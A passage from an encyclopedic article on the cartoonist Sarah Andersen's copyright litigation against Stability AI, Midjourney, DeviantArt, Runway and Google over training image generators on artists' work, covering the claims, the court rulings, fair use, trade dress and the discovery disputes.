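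Andersen's own career has so far survived. She published another collection in 2024 and won a Harvey Award in 2025, though she may have lost commissions or merchandise sales to imitations. With her large, loyal audience, she is also better protected than the concept artists she worried about in the essay, who draw designs for films and games and depend on clients.

### Credit, consent and compensation

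In the 2023 interview with Popverse, Andersen said she was part of a large group of artists asking AI companies for "the three C's: Credit, consent, and compensation". She called this the right way to coexist with AI.

Consent is the clearest of the three demands. In 2022, artists had no say before their pictures entered the training set and little chance of removing them afterward. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the career of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, told Heikkilä that she had emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his work and never got an answer. Requiring developers to ask first would have given artists a say. The main practical argument against this rule is that it would have made a training set of hundreds of millions of images far harder to assemble. The illustrator Karla Ortiz suggested that companies could use public-domain pictures and make agreements with artists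 and museums.

Crediting artists for a generated image is harder, because a vast number of pictures may each have influenced it slightly. Su and colleagues describe the existing methods for tracing those influences as needing a lot of computation. The methods also require knowledge of the training set, which companies often keep secret. Even on the simpler task of identifying which artist a user had named, none of the methods Su and colleagues tested was right in more than 91 percent of cases.

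Paying artists raises the same problem, except when the user types an artist's name. Then the company has a record of whose style the user wanted and could in principle pay that artist. Andersen didn't tell Popverse how she would calculate a fee, or whether it should depend on the training or on the pictures people make afterward.

The three C's address her complaint about training much better than her complaint about impersonation, because an artist who agreed to the training and was paid for it could still be impersonated. They would not have prevented the edited strips of 2016, and they would not stop a user from uploading one of her comics today.

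Andersen objects to how companies built image generators and to what people can do with them. She does not reject AI altogether, and wrote in the essay that many artists are "not completely against the technology". She takes no position in the essay or the Popverse interview on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of it. Both predate the tools and company rules of 2025 and 2026.

Andersen advised young artists to keep learning to draw by hand. She told Popverse that making art takes a huge amount of personal knowledge, and that this matters whether they want a career or only want to draw for themselves.

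## Andersen as a plaintiff

Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on January 13, 2023, two weeks after her *New York Times* essay appeared. DeviantArt, an online community for artists, had recently launched a generator built on Stable Diffusion. Two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, joined her in the suit, which they filed in federal court in San Francisco. It was a proposed class action, meaning that a judge had not yet approved it to proceed on behalf of many people in the same position. Andersen is the lead plaintiff in the sense that her name comes first in the case title, *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

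In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the artists called Stable Diffusion "a complex collage tool". They alleged that Stability AI had copied billions of pictures without permission and that its model stored them in compressed form. They argued that everything the model produced was therefore a derivative work, a new work based on an older one, which only the copyright owner may make or authorize. They also alleged that people were already selling AI pictures in the style of particular artists and "siphoning commissions" from them.

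The plaintiffs claimed that the training set included more than 200 of Andersen's works, compared with more than 30 of McKernan's and at least twelve of Ortiz's. They attached Andersen's copyright registrations for sixteen collections that included some of those works, but they did not identify any generated picture that copied one of hers. They also conceded that the model's pictures were generally unlikely to closely match anything in its training data, which made the collage comparison hard to defend.

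### Sixteen registrations

US law generally requires American artists to register a work before suing over it. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their pictures, and at a hearing in July 2023 the artists' lawyer confirmed that the two were not making copyright claims. Andersen was therefore the only one of the three making a copyright claim.

On October 30, 2023, Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the complaint, but gave the artists a chance to rewrite most of the claims. At this stage a judge takes the facts in a complaint as true and decides only whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Orrick still found the complaint "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023).

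Orrick limited Andersen's copyright claim to the sixteen collections, and her lawyers did not dispute this. The companies also wanted her to list each registered work in the training set, but Orrick did not require it. Andersen had confirmed that her results on Have I Been Trained included registered works. Because LAION's index was so large, Orrick thought it plausible that the index covered everything she had both registered as part of a collection and put online.

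He left the companies free to challenge the search results later. Cleary Gottlieb (2023), the law firm that represents Midjourney, made the same reservation in its summary of the ruling. His leniency seems sensible, since the companies could know much better than Andersen what they had used.

The only claim to survive intact was that Stability AI had infringed Andersen's copyrights by copying her work for training. Stability AI disputed the facts but did not argue that the allegation was insufficient. Orrick dismissed the copyright claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt because the artists had not explained clearly enough what either company had copied. He also dismissed the artists' claims over the use of their names because they had given no example of a company using any of the three names in advertising. *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, by Ball, Lalla and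 colleagues, describes Orrick as the first federal judge to rule on a challenge of this kind to a copyright suit over generative AI.

### Copies inside the model

The artists tried again a month later with the *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Seven more joined the original three, among them Greg Rutkowski and the cartoonists Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis. They also sued Runway AI, which had worked with Stability AI on Stable Diffusion. They now argued that companies had infringed their copyrights by downloading the pictures for training, by making a model that was itself a copy of them, and by distributing that model.

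The simplest argument is about downloading. LAION-5B contains links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so a company has to copy the pictures before it can train a model on them. This copying can infringe copyright even if the finished model never produces anything like the originals, unless a defense such as fair use applies.

It is harder to show that the model itself contains copies. The artists cited a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte model that could recreate any of them. Mostaque was probably exaggerating, because two gigabytes shared among roughly 600 million images comes to about three bytes each, enough to store the color of a single pixel.

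A model can still memorize some pictures, especially ones that appear many times in the training set. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini had obtained near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. DeviantArt replied that the researchers had studied 350,000 of the most duplicated images and found only 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200. A much-reposted strip such as "Waking Up" seems more likely than most pictures to have been memorized, but the artists had not alleged that the model could produce an identical copy of any of their works.

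On August 12, 2024, Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies go forward in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), he reasoned that a model could contain a work even if it held the work only as mathematics, much as a film is still a film on videotape. He did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains Andersen's comics, which depends on the evidence.

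Whether a model is itself a copy matters most for DeviantArt, which did not train a model and is in the case because its generator runs on Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt warned that under the artists' theory, the millions of others who had downloaded and used such models would also be infringers. The artists have also asked for all unlawful copies to be destroyed, according to the two sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). If a model is itself a copy, that could mean destroying the model.

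Midjourney objected to Andersen's and Kaye's registrations in particular, arguing that some were for compilations and covered only the new material in each, which the artists had not identified. This could be a problem for a cartoonist whose books mix strips from the web with new ones, because LAION was most likely to find the strips already on the web. Orrick noted that each artist with a copyright claim over the LAION images had at least one registration that looked valid, which was enough for the time being.

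Orrick permanently dismissed the artists' claim that companies had stripped signatures and other ownership information from their pictures. He acknowledged that judges disagreed about the law, but read it as applying only to identical copies.

### A style, a striped shirt and trade dress

Copyright protects particular drawings, words and stories, but not a general drawing style. Otherwise, the first cartoonist to combine big eyes with simple black lines could have stopped everyone else, including Andersen, from doing the same. The boundary isn't always clear, because US courts also protect sufficiently distinctive characters. A generated picture of Andersen's heroine might therefore infringe her copyright even if she never drew that scene.

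AI companies rely on this limit. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing partly that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look". PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), on a website that tracks AI copyright cases, covers their motions.

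Trade dress may give Andersen a way around the problem. US trademark law protects a product's distinctive look, or trade dress, against imitations that are likely to confuse buyers. Buyers must associate the look with the product's maker, and competitors must not need it for practical reasons.

Andersen and four other artists made this claim against Midjourney alone. Its chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of artists to promote the styles its generator could produce, and all five were on it. The list had 4,700 names according to the court papers, and about 16,000 according to The Art Newspaper. The artists described Andersen's work as "simple, cartoony, and often strictly in black and white", and cited the young woman in *Sarah's Scribbles*, with her dark hair, big eyes and striped shirt. They also accused Midjourney of false endorsement, arguing that customers might think the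 artists on the list had approved the product.

Orrick allowed both claims to continue. He agreed that nobody could protect "simple, cartoony drawings" in general. But he wanted to consider the features in combination, along with Midjourney's use of the artists' names and the artists' allegation that part of Midjourney's software worked as a database of the look of their work. He acknowledged a trademark treatise which reports that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style. He thought those cases did not readily fit the accusations against Midjourney, and he left the issue to be decided on a fuller record.

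Andersen seems better placed to claim trade dress than some of the other plaintiffs. Readers can recognize her character at a glance, while the artists described Rutkowski's look as lavish fantasy scenes in a classical painting style, which would fit many painters. But any trade dress Andersen has is probably limited to *Sarah's Scribbles*, since *Fangs* looks so different.

Confusion may also be hard to prove. Someone who types Andersen's name into Midjourney presumably knows she isn't drawing the result. Her lawyers will probably have to show that other people mistake such pictures for hers, or believe she approved the service. The two sides were still arguing in December 2025 about how much more the artists had to disclose about their trade dress, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI copyright suits.

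### Fair use and Andersen's income

The companies' main defense to the copyright claims is fair use, the US legal rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether the use is commercial and whether it creates something new; the kind of work copied; the amount taken; and the effect on the market for the original. In 2024 DeviantArt asked Orrick to accept the defense immediately, partly because the training set was so large, but he said he needed evidence.

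US courts disagree on whether fair use covers AI training. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware rejected the defense for a company that trained a legal search tool on a rival's material. In June 2025 two judges in Orrick's court accepted it for language models trained on books. One of them, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and he suggested that large numbers of competing AI works could defeat the defense in other cases. By February 2026 the next ruling looked likely to come in Concord Music's suit against Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

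Financial evidence could therefore decide the case. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros, who handles the disputes over evidence, ordered Stability AI to identify its business customers to the artists. She agreed that the customers' identities were relevant to fair use, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request* (2026) recorded. The list might help the artists find companies that used to commission illustrations and now generate them.

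In November 2026, Cisneros ordered the artists to list all their income from art, by source, from January 1, 2020 through 2025, but refused to make them hand over their tax returns, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. The period begins more than two years before the release of Stable Diffusion and ends more than three years after it, so each side can look for a change in the artists' income.

Andersen's income figures will be hard to interpret. Her income probably rose and fell with her books, which include *Fangs* in 2020 and others in 2021, 2022 and 2024. She might have earned even more in a good year without image generators, and a bad year could have other causes. The breakdown by source should help, because a fall in commissions or licensing would support the artists' case better than a fall in book royalties. A client who needs a drawing can generate one, but a reader who wants the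 next *Sarah's Scribbles* collection still has to buy it from Andersen's publisher.

### Eight artists or millions

By January 2026, the remaining plaintiffs were Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Kaye, Ellis, Gregory Manchess, Gerald Brom and Jingna Zhang. McKernan and Hawke Southworth were no longer plaintiffs. The eight believe the class they want to represent has millions of members. They argue that the main questions are the same for every member, because each company copied all the members' pictures for the same purpose and will presumably offer the same defense.

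The companies reply that individual questions will outweigh the common ones. Their objection has some force, since each artist may have to prove that they own a picture, that they registered it and that a company trained on it. Market harm may also differ between a bestselling cartoonist and a painter who lives on commissions.

The artists want statutory damages, which US law normally sets at between $750 and $30,000 for each work. Even the minimum would come to $750 million for a million registered works. Andersen's own share might be modest, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting statutory damages, so her sixteen collections might count as sixteen works, however many drawings they contain.

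### Evidence disputes and delays

The artists have had trouble getting evidence and finding someone to analyze it. In June 2025 Cisneros ruled that Midjourney did not have to hand over training data from sources other than LAION (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, 2025). The artists' copyright claims against Midjourney concerned only the LAION data. They can renew the request if they explain how the other datasets' contents would help them answer Midjourney's fair use defense.

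The next month, Cisneros barred the artists from showing the companies' most confidential material to their chosen expert, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist who develops tools that help artists resist imitation by AI. Konnath (2025) reports in *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row* that this work made him a "functional competitor" of the companies. Orrick upheld the ban in *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The ban was a serious setback because the people who know most about protecting artists from image generators may face the same objection.

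In the *Joint Case Management Statement*, the artists said they needed more time partly because it was difficult to find a suitable expert. They also complained that Stability AI had given them about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files or other objects, without a guide to its contents. Stability AI replied that it kept the data that way itself. All the companies blamed the artists for any delay, and Runway accused them of repeatedly obstructing meetings about the evidence.

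Orrick has postponed the main hearing twice in 2026, both times at the artists' request. In February he moved it from November 4, 2026 to February 17, 2027. In September he moved it to September 29, 2027, over Stability AI's opposition, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He said he did not expect to grant another postponement. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026.

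At the hearing, Orrick will consider whether to approve the class and whether to grant summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. A jury trial had been set for April 5, 2027, but the case now has no trial date.

Courts may decide some of the same questions first in other suits. In April 2026, another judge in the district declined to dismiss most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI over more than 12 million photographs (Bloomberg Law, *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal*, 2026). Disney and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025.

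### The suit against Google

In April 2024 Andersen, Zhang and the cartoonists Hope Larson and Jessica Fink also sued Google, accusing it of copying their work without permission to train its image generator, Imagen. Their suit, another proposed class action, concerns LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller index than LAION-5B. Google's researchers had disclosed in 2022 that they trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, and Andersen and Zhang had already found their own pictures in the index while preparing the *First Amended Complaint* against Stability AI and the other defendants.

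The court later combined the artists' suit with one that writers had brought over Google's language models. The combined case was still pending in January 2026. By then, Runway had asked Cisneros to order Andersen and Zhang to hand over material from the Google case in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.
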